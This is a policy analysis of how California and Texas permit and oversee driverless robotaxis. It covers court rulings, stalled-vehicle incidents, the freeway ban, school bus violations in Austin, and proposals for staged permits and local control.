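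The city mainly argued that the CPUC had looked only at passenger safety and ignored its duty to the public. The court answered that the CPUC had chosen that focus as policy in 2020 because the DMV had a complementary duty to ensure safety on the road. It found that the CPUC had reasonably relied on the DMV, which knew far more about automated vehicles.

The court added that nobody, including San Francisco, had challenged the Deployment Decision, and that the CPUC did not have to revisit its policy choices in each permit. SFMTA and SFCTA had asked the CPUC for a rehearing, so the court presumably meant that nobody had gone on to sue. San Francisco's best chance to contest the limit may therefore have been in 2021, but that was a year before the first of the 92 stops, and the city would have had little evidence about blocked fire engines to show a judge. In its protest against Waymo, SFMTA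 wrote that nobody had anticipated these obstructions. The city had foreseen that the safety of other road users might need attention, and had proposed a goal on it.

San Francisco also argued that a permit this controversial should not have gone through the advice letter process. The court held that the CPUC may choose its own procedures and had followed the one it set in 2020.

The court accepted that Waymo had a good safety record. Its driverless cars had been in few incidents, and those were fairly minor. The city pointed to traffic violations, but the CPUC denies or revokes permits only for "repeated or egregious" ones, and the court saw only isolated cases. The court also rejected the city's comparison of crash rates. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025) reported that the judges criticized an "extrapolated number" based on limited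 data. Most of the 92 stops had involved Cruise, so by suing over Waymo, San Francisco had also put the better of the two companies' records before the court.

The ruling upheld the CPUC's choice to concentrate on passengers but, unlike the Vermont Yankee decision, did not turn that choice into a statutory limit. According to Perkins Coie, the court held only that the choice was reasonable. The CPUC can still adopt street safety criteria.

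### Less deference, but the same test

Seven months later, the Supreme Court of California changed how judges review the CPUC. The case, *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025), concerned the price that utilities pay for power from customers' solar panels. Environmental groups said the CPUC had failed to count benefits to society at large. Applying a test from 1968, a lower court had upheld the CPUC because its reading bore a reasonable relation to the statute.

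The Supreme Court of California held that this test no longer applies to most CPUC decisions, including those on transportation, because the legislature had broadened judicial review in the 1990s. Courts must now use independent judgment about what the statutes mean. The justices sent the solar case back without deciding which benefits the CPUC had to count.

The solar dispute and San Francisco's are both about whether the CPUC may focus on the people who use a service and leave out effects on everyone else. A court hearing the robotaxi case today would have to decide for itself whether "carrier and public safety" obliges the CPUC to consider the public when it grants a permit. San Francisco would have a better chance than it had in January 2025, but it could still lose, because the phrase is in a statement of purpose and a judge could conclude that the legislature left the CPUC free to promote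 public safety by relying on the DMV. Judges would probably still defer to the CPUC on facts, such as whether Waymo's record is good.

The test has hardly changed. CPUC staff have approved three further expansions of Waymo's service under the 2020 decision, in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The most recent disposition approved an updated Passenger Safety Plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. It allowed Waymo to start service in Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

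The CPUC has been quicker to ask for information than to change its criteria. It adopted new data reporting requirements in November 2024, about two and a half years after the first stops in San Francisco's count. In a new rulemaking, it asked how robotaxi stoppages during the December 2025 blackout had affected police and fire services, according to SFMTA (2026). Baker's proposed decision of September 2026 dealt mainly with administration, such as exemptions from vehicle equipment rules and the reinstatement of permits. California's penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes came the following month, more than four years after the first of the 92 stops.

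## California robotaxis: failures after the permits were granted

When the CPUC left street safety to the DMV in 2023, it relied partly on the DMV's power to suspend a company whose cars proved unsafe. In principle, that power could make up for narrow permit criteria, because a company could later lose its permit over a harm that nobody considered when the permit was granted. Four incidents since then have tested this. The DMV acted within about three weeks when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and within a week when Waymo cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway. But Waymo kept its permits after its cars stalled across San Francisco in a blackout, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes, and after large numbers of them got stuck again on July 4, 2026.

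### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over them before it stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and traveled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

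Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. It suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash, on October 24.

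The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit because it found that the cars were not safe for the public, as they might be unable to respond properly when a pedestrian was hurt, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended Cruise's permit to test cars without a driver, citing a rule that it must act immediately if the safety of people on the road requires it (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but that would not pause the suspension. The suspension had no end date, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car.

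The DMV acted quickly and firmly, and might have acted sooner if Cruise had shown it the whole video. But its suspension order did not mention the stops that San Francisco had been complaining about, even though it removed the cars responsible for most of the city's 92 reported stops. If the Cruise car had stayed where it first stopped and the company had been open about the crash, Cruise might well have kept its permit and its cars might well have continued to block streets.

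On the day the DMV suspended Cruise's autonomous vehicles, San Francisco's city attorney again called on the CPUC to reverse the expansion it had approved in August. The office's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) described the two agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping.

### The blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco. Waymo later told the CPUC that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had 1,593 "stoppage events" of more than two minutes. In 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on without being retrieved. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which quotes these figures, calculates that as many as 64 stops might have required someone to come and move the car.

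Waymo also said that experts would have to review the stops manually to evaluate them. That is reasonable, because the total includes both cars that block an ambulance and cars that wait three minutes at a dark traffic light behind a line of human drivers, and the second problem is much smaller.

The city's own count was much lower. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It drew on emergency and non-emergency calls, fire department leaders and transit operators. About a fifth of the 42 reports mentioned emergency services and a quarter mentioned more than one car. In seven, a Waymo blocked a bus or train, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thought it had missed many other incidents because city staff were too busy to write them down.

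Fire department records describe three cases in detail. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Seventh and Natoma Streets, but a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, a Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, although the city had twice sent messages asking companies to keep their cars out of the area. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the first message.

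Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The hotline was a known weakness, because dispatchers had called it five times during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

SFMTA warned against drawing precise conclusions because the blackout itself caused delays, which the city could not easily separate from those added by stranded cars. Emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city said it cared less about assigning blame for that night than about preparing for bigger disasters and bigger fleets. The warning matters most for the citywide totals and less for the ambulance, since the fire department recorded what had stopped it.

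The blackout also showed a practical limit to suspension. Waymo suspended its own service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. A DMV suspension order that evening would not have done much better, because suspending a company's permission to drive does not move cars that have already stopped.

The CPUC reacted quickly, sending questions about the blackout to the companies and cities on January 6, 2026, but such questions do not bind a company to do anything.

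### The traffic jams of July 4

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on July 4, 2026, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic leaving the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge, afterwards. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, and one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries.

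Waymo's share of the blame is even less clear here than it was for the blackout. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, pointed to several causes, including an unexpectedly large crowd and the many visitors who came in their own cars. Uber sent a letter blaming obstructions by Waymo, but the two companies compete for riders in the city. SFMTA also had reason to apologize that week because of long lines for its buses.

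Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for new statewide standards. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he argued that state rules did not adequately cover how driverless cars operate during major incidents, "planned or not". He also said that the manual overrides that let police and firefighters take control of a stalled car had reportedly not worked as designed. He wanted the companies to prove their systems could handle large events. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was discussing the lessons with officials.

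Lurie had to write a letter because the city had no permit to suspend. But since July 1, 2026, AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, has let local emergency officials send companies an electronic "geofencing" message that marks off an area. The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This power was three days old on the night of the fireworks, and it would probably have helped only if officials had used it early, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot leave in two minutes. It is also debatable whether a crowded fireworks show counts as an emergency before something goes wrong.

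Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from major events might work temporarily but not permanently, because people such as hospital workers still need to travel. He also called the jams an early warning that the cars might next time trap people or delay firefighters, although the blackout had already shown that they could delay firefighters.

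### The freeway ban of November 2026

The DMV reacted very differently to a problem on the freeways. Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area were involved in 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May 2026, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Waymo filed a voluntary recall with NHTSA and kept its cars off highways until it could update their software. The DMV imposed its own restrictions after incidents on May 18. Waymo resumed driverless freeway service later that year.

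On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV modified Waymo's permit to ban driverless operation on freeways. The ban became public on November 17.

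The California DMV has banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept driving into zones where people were working. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo proves that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has given no timeline.

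Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and pointed out that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. But it also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In earlier disputes, the company has cited figures of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If accurate, that record is a good reason to keep the cars on ordinary streets, but it provides little information about a specific fault that came back after the company had tried to repair it.

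The DMV imposed the ban six days after the Route 101 incident, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. The ban stopped only one part of Waymo's service, whereas the DMV had stopped all of Cruise's commercial operations. The narrower scope made it much easier for the DMV to act early, because most riders could still get home.

### Why stalled cars did not cost Waymo its permit

The DMV's legal tests may cover stalled cars. Under the current standard, quoted in Inside Global Tech, the agency must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury" before it allows commercial service. It may revoke a permit if the cars pose such a risk or an imminent hazard. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk". A car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes could very plausibly exacerbate an injury, so the DMV would have had an argument for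 restricting Waymo after the blackout.

The different outcomes are therefore probably due more to the DMV's judgment than to a gap in its powers. It had some good reasons to treat the freeway incidents more severely. A car moving at speed toward construction workers could kill several people in seconds, while most stalled cars only annoy other drivers. The DMV could also remove the freeway risk by banning the cars from one type of road. But a power cut can strand cars anywhere in the city, and a ban on driving during blackouts would take effect only after the traffic lights had gone out.

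Still, the DMV imposed the freeway ban mainly because of a repeated problem, and the stalled cars were also a repeated problem, which San Francisco had been reporting since 2022. A limit on the number of cars would have reduced the risk without ending the service, and the DMV has had explicit authority to impose one since it revised its rules in April 2026.

The power to suspend permits has worked fairly well against dangers that look like traffic accidents, but it has done little about a harm that is small on most days and serious on a few. A single stopped robotaxi seems too minor to justify taking away a permit, and by the time many stop at once, the harm has already happened. A regulator is more likely to prevent this harm by requiring backup staff, a working hotline or a smaller fleet in advance.

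### What the DMV's revised rules cover

The DMV began working on new rules before the blackout and adopted them on April 28, 2026. Several of them apply to what went wrong in December. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, and annually update their plans for working with them. The DMV phased in some provisions over the following months. It can now also restrict a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and in what weather, when public safety requires it.

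The rules also implement AB 1777. Police officers who see a driverless car commit a moving violation can send the company a notice of noncompliance. This solves the problem of having no driver to ticket, but according to Wheelfront, the notice is neither a ticket nor a fine. The company must report the details of the incident, so the notice mainly creates a record that the DMV can use later. Geofencing messages have more force because the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter a closed area or fail to leave it.

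The biggest change at the permit stage is the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover hardware and software failures, cybersecurity, the safety of the AI and how the company runs its operations. The agency can ask outside experts to help review it. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV acknowledged that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so it lets each company explain which standards it used and requires a description of the evidence rather than all of it. This is sensible for a young technology, but it leaves much of the choice of standards to the company.

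A company applying for its first deployment permit for driverless cars must now summarize every stalled car, or "vehicle immobilization", from the previous 12 months of testing. A permit holder that wants to expand must submit an updated safety case and show at least 25,000 miles of testing, and the DMV can ask it for more information. Permit holders must also report immobilizations regularly, so the DMV should learn about Waymo's stops in any case.

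How much the regulator learns depends on how "immobilization" is defined. The California DMV explained that an immobilization involves manual intervention, such as a person getting in to drive the car away. If only those stops count, at most about 64 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout would qualify. A car that blocked a fire engine for ten minutes and then drove off by itself might not appear in the figures.

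The agency expects to do much of its work after issuing a permit. When trucking companies objected to listing every route their driverless trucks would use, the agency dropped the requirement, saying it could rely on the safety case, regular data and "post-permitting controls", such as requests for information about particular incidents. Cities have a minor role in the permit process. Before robotaxis arrive, the company must tell local authorities which roads the vehicles will use and when, and whom to contact, but it does not need their agreement.

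### The approval of August 2026

On August 14, 2026, less than six weeks after the July 4 jams, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. In its letter to Waymo, the CPUC stated that the staff could decide only whether the company's updated Passenger Safety Plan met the requirements of the 2020 decision.

San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the San Francisco blackout and fearing that stalled Waymos would block its buses and trolley tracks. Staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, because the DMV was responsible for determining whether the cars could operate safely on public roads. They referred the agency's request for local control to the CPUC's general rulemaking.

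The DMV approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, a month before the blackout. The CPUC approved the expansion eight months after the blackout but did not treat road safety as its job. Neither agency therefore weighed the blackout, the best evidence of what a large fleet does in an emergency, when it approved the expansion. Each agency reviewed the application when and how its rules required, so this could happen without anyone hiding or ignoring evidence.

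The blackout did affect the CPUC's review slightly. In May, staff asked Waymo how it would keep riders safe during "operational disruptions". Waymo described its incident response teams and how it would communicate with riders, and staff accepted the answer. Like the Federal Power Commission, which could consider job discrimination only as a cost to customers, staff asked about an excluded harm by treating it as a matter within their remit, in this case rider safety. Their question did not cover the safety of other people, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stalled Waymo.

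As with Cruise's application in 2023, the expansion had broad support. Staff received 29 favorable responses to the original application, from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and bicycle coalitions. Even with wider criteria, the CPUC would have had to weigh the benefits these supporters described against the stalled cars.

### The fight over stoppage data

The CPUC could widen its criteria in the general rulemaking it opened in August 2025 (R.25-08-013). SFMTA has asked it to require an emergency plan from every company, in proportion to the size of the company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies about their plans, test the plans in joint exercises and revise them as their fleets expand. SFMTA has also asked for data on every stoppage, including its location and duration.

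Companies have had to report stoppages to the CPUC since January 2025, but San Francisco cannot see the details because Waymo has claimed they are confidential. The city knows there were 1,593 stops in the blackout only because Waymo chose to publish the total. It does not know how many were near fire stations or hospitals, or how many lasted half an hour.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) includes a report criticizing the CPUC for not ruling on such claims and for listing some as "under review" for more than three years. The city fears a repeat of its experience with companies like Uber and Lyft. The CPUC repeatedly ruled that these companies' trip data should be public but, according to the report, had released only one year of it.

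Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting some of their data, such as detailed trip records that could reveal their business strategy or where a rider lives. Raw stoppage counts could also mislead the public if they include cars waiting in ordinary traffic. But anyone on the street can see a stalled car, so its location and the length of the stop are hardly trade secrets. The CPUC could withhold the records from the public and still give them to the city's emergency planners, who need them most.

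If the companies' complete records remain confidential, the city's next request for stricter criteria will have to rely on the kind of evidence that the CPUC dismissed as anecdotes in 2023.

### San Francisco's proposed permit stages

The report, which SFCTA's board approved on September 30, 2025, sets out a permit system in which regulators would consider stalled cars from the start. A company would operate first with safety drivers, then in a small driverless pilot without fares, and then in three commercial stages that gradually allow more cars, higher speeds, busier areas and longer hours. To advance, it would have to drive a minimum number of miles and keep its rates of crashes, stops and obstructions of first responders below set limits. A regulator could move it back a stage.

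The limits become stricter as the fleet grows:

| Limit per 100 million miles | Driverless pilot | First commercial stage | Second commercial stage | Third commercial stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructions of first responders | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Unplanned stops over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |

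In the pilot, a car could average one unplanned stop of more than two minutes every 200 miles. By the last stage, it could average only one every 8,000 miles. At that rate, the 1,593 stops in the blackout would use up the allowance for about 12.7 million miles of driving. The comparison is rough because Waymo may define a stoppage differently from the city, but it suggests that one bad day could put a company far over the limit.

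Counting stops also provides useful evidence after fewer miles than counting deaths. The framework limits deaths to the national rate for human drivers, excluding drunk drivers, which is 1.33 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a company that drove 5 million miles, the minimum for the last stage, would expect about 0.07 deaths, so a record of no deaths would prove almost nothing. The framework would allow 625 unplanned stops of more than two minutes over the same distance, which is enough to tell a good company from a bad one. SFCTA presents the framework as a way to limit the public's exposure to risk and does not claim it would prove the cars are safe.

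The framework's numerical limits are less convincing. SFCTA calls its crash limits placeholders, and it justified the limits on stops by converting them into everyday terms, such as about one obstruction of first responders per week. This conversion describes what a city might tolerate, but it gives no evidence of how much harm a weekly obstruction does. SFCTA also tested the framework on an imaginary company with simulated data because real data were not available.

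The fleet caps are also fairly loose. In the last stage, a company could run 1,000 cars for every 250,000 residents, or more than 3,000 in San Francisco. Waymo had 829 in the outage area during the blackout, so the last-stage cap would not have prevented that night's problems, though the performance limits might have kept the company from reaching that stage.

The DMV has since adopted part of the idea. Its new rules require companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for commercial service. But the rules require only 50,000 miles in each phase, while SFCTA wanted 2 million miles with a safety driver before the driverless pilot.

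### Arguments for and against local control

The case for giving cities more power is partly that their employees have to deal with the failures. When a Waymo stalls in front of a fire engine, city firefighters have to move it and dispatchers have to wait on hold. City officials also know when a street will be full of people and which routes ambulances use. And SFMTA has observed that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. If that is right, a power to suspend is a poor substitute for a say in the permit decision, because a city loses most of its influence once the company has its permit.

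Waymo has repeated the CPUC's 2020 argument that local vetoes would create a patchwork of rules. A robotaxi trip can easily cross several city limits, and a car would be less useful if it had to obey different speed or fleet limits in each town. Cities may also have mixed motives. San Diego's transit agency regulates taxis, and its protest warned that Waymo would both block trolley tracks and hurt the taxi industry. An agency with a veto could cite blocked tracks when its real concern was protecting taxis, much as town boards could cite a cell tower's looks when their real concern was radiation.

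AB 1777 is a reasonable compromise for emergencies because it lets local officials close an area for a limited time without letting them decide who may operate. It does not limit the number of cars on an ordinary day, but the state could do so by applying San Francisco's stages itself. The same rules would apply everywhere, which would answer most of the objection to a patchwork of local limits, and a cap based on population would adjust to each city without a local vote. Cities could supply evidence about stops and obstructions, but a state agency would decide how it affected the permit. A city that wanted to protect its taxis from competition would therefore need records of blocked streets.

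## Texas robotaxis and authorization based on company statements

Texas also requires robotaxi companies to get state authorization, but it demands far less of them than California does with its two permits. A company states that its cars meet a short list of requirements, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must then authorize it. The department cannot ask about past crashes or blocked ambulances at that stage. It can act on dangerous driving later, but only if someone is likely to be seriously hurt, and only after giving the company time to fix the problem.

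### What a company has to state

In 2017, Texas passed SB 2205, which let automated vehicles use public roads without a permit. The cars had to comply with certain federal laws, carry Texas registration and title, and have data recorders, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a later bill. SB 2205 also barred cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on how the vehicles operated, so they could not set conditions on a robotaxi service, though police could still ticket the cars.

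The legislature changed this in 2025 by large majorities. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* keeps the ban on city regulation but lets state agencies regulate automated vehicles if they do not discriminate against them. It also requires a TxDMV authorization for any company that carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The applicant gives its contact details and describes each car. It must also file a statement, from itself or the manufacturer, that each car:

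- can comply with Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including federal safety standards
- can reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system fails
- has Texas registration and title
- has liability insurance or self-insurance.

Finally, the applicant certifies that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach the company's support staff, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether the automated system is driving.

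TxDMV "shall approve" an application once it has verified that the application is complete, so the criteria are almost purely a closed list. The authorization is free and does not expire.

The fourth item on the list does little to prevent blocked ambulances. The statute defines a minimal risk condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a collision, so a car that fails and stops in front of an ambulance could still be doing what the company promised.

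Dallas asked TxDMV to require applicants to submit their crash history and proof that they had coordinated with the community. In *Adoption of New Chapter 220* (2025), TxDMV replied that the statute did not allow it to require either. Austin asked for training with local emergency crews, reports on collisions and emergency interactions, and a 24-hour contact for keeping the cars out of an area during an emergency. The department said these requests were also outside its authority. It accepted one suggestion from Austin, to clarify that companies must report each car they add to their fleets.

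The department was probably right about crash history, since it could not have used the information to refuse anyone authorization. But it may have read its powers too narrowly on a smaller request, in which case at least part of the limit would be self-imposed. Austin wanted companies to disclose when a car has no driver controls, so that firefighters would know. SB 2807 lets the department decide what "vehicle descriptive information" an applicant must provide, and whether a car has a steering wheel seems to fit that phrase.

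### The companies on the register

Companies have needed an authorization since May 28, 2026. The state's register then gave the first official count of their fleets. Waymo had 577 vehicles and Tesla had 42, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Avride had 317, Nuro had 47 and Zoox had 35. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists trucking companies such as Aurora and Kodiak AI among those that have filed emergency plans, although filing a plan does not prove that a company has an authorization.

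The fleets have grown since. Waymo had 736 registered vehicles by September 1, according to a copy of the state's records in Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026). In *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, Hale (2026) reports that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, by late November, but that riders had spotted fewer than half of them on the road.

Tesla's application also shows how heavily Texas relies on company statements. The Texas scheme covers cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves without human intervention, at least under limited conditions. The Next Web noted that Tesla certified its cars as Level 4 after classifying them as Level 2, which is driver assistance that a person must supervise. The Texas application process does not test whether Tesla has improved its system enough to justify the change. Texas also accepts a written statement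 that the cars meet federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is auditing the basis on which Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets those standards.

### The school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to do so.

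The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses that film cars passing an extended stop arm. None of its drivers had reported a Waymo, and the district reviewed its footage only after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By October it had found 12 violations. On October 29 it asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

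Waymo had already been working on the fault, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features meant to stop them getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September, a car waiting behind a stopped bus might drive on because its software wrongly determined that it was holding up the bus. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17.

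A feature designed to prevent the kind of obstruction San Francisco had complained about made cars drive past children getting off a bus. A regulator that considers only one of these harms could therefore push a company toward causing the other.

On November 5, Waymo assured the district that the update was in place. By November 20, when the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo again, there had been five more violations. Austin ISD's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

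Some of those five violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But Waymo refused to stop operating its cars during school hours. The district's police chief told reporters that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). A bus camera filmed another violation in December, after every car had received the update.

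Waymo filed a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles with NHTSA on December 10, 79 days after the first known case. All the cars already had the new software by then, so the recall put the repair on the federal record without changing the cars further. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count reached 23 by late January.

One of the January violations had a different cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo stopped correctly for a bus on January 12 and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

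Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* put the district's total at a little over 7,000 illegal passes. Waymo's 23 are a tiny share of that total, but its cars were also a tiny share of Austin's traffic, so the two figures do not show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are more likely to pass a bus illegally. Waymo reported no collisions from the software fault.

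In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of Austin's first 23 incidents came before then, so NHTSA presumably knows of many others, either in other cities or later in the school year. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no school bus citation since March 2026, which suggests a later improvement.

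### Who could have stopped the cars

For nearly the whole school year, no Texas body could order Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses. SB 2807 was already law, but companies did not have to comply with it until May 28, 2026.

| Body | Powers before May 28, 2026 | Powers since then |
|---|---|---|
| Austin ISD | Film violations, seek fines, ask Waymo to stop | The same, and complain to TxDMV |
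| City of Austin | Ticket Waymo, but not regulate its service | The same |
| TxDMV | None over Waymo's driving | Restrict or suspend cars likely to cause serious injury |
| NHTSA | Investigate and seek a recall | The same |

The fines were too small to matter much to a company owned by Alphabet. If the $2,100 covered all 12 early violations, each cost Waymo $175. Austin continues to issue tickets, and Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) suggests that most are for parking.

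NHTSA was the only body in the table with real power over Waymo's software that fall. It had opened an investigation on October 17, and on November 24 one of its officials asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The official did not order Waymo to stop, and Waymo kept driving.

### The test for suspension

TxDMV may now act against a car if it is "not in safe operational condition" and its operation endangers the public. Under SB 2807, operation endangers the public if it "has resulted in or is likely to result in serious bodily injury". In Texas criminal law, that term covers only injuries that cause death, a substantial risk of death, or lasting damage.

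The first half of this test is much more open-ended than the list of requirements for getting an authorization. The statute does not define "safe operational condition" or limit the kinds of fault that count. A car that passes school buses could qualify, and perhaps so could one that strands an ambulance carrying a dying patient. The second half excludes most robotaxi errors. The brief ambulance delay in Austin in March 2026 would almost certainly not meet it. TxDMV's guidance, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, says the department is unlikely to act in cases below the threshold.

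Illegally passing school buses is a harder case because of the word "likely". A single illegal pass will probably hurt nobody, but a fleet that does it every week for years may well kill a child. The department has said that SB 2807 has it regulate each vehicle individually rather than as part of a fleet, which makes it harder to rely on the fleet's cumulative risk. It could answer that all the cars run the same software, so a fault in one car's software is present in all of them. Regulating vehicles individually is a bigger problem for stalled cars, because the worst delays come when many cars stop at once.

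Even when a car meets the test, the department cannot suspend it immediately. It must first send the company its evidence and a reasonable deadline for correcting the problem. If the company corrects the problem and certifies how, there is no penalty. Otherwise the department issues a decision, which the company can ask it to review within 10 days. The suspension starts only when that decision is final. The company can then demand a hearing, and the suspension lapses if the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the final decision.

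TxDMV treats missing paperwork more strictly. It can immediately suspend a company's authorization if the company does not update its documents. When Dallas asked for a way to suspend companies quickly over safety, the department pointed to this power and noted that it could demand current documents within five days if it suspected a danger. But it could not use this power against a company with dangerous cars if the company submitted its documents on time.

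If this process had been available in November 2025, the video of the student in the road would have been good grounds for a notice. Waymo would have offered its software update as the correction. The department could have cited the later violations as evidence that the problem remained, so the process might have put more pressure on Waymo than the district's letter did.

TxDMV does not appear to have used the test against Waymo so far. Waymo was still authorized on September 1, 2026, and Platform Aeronaut's copy of its record showed no closed complaints. This is weak evidence of how the department will behave, because open complaints would not appear there and Waymo's last reported school bus citation came before the power took effect.

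### The case for the Texas approach

A company with insured, registered cars can start quickly in Texas without having to persuade an official that its service is a good idea. It also needs only one authorization for the whole state, which matters for driverless trucks that cross many counties. Cities cannot veto the authorization, and the department cannot delay an application because of negative news coverage.

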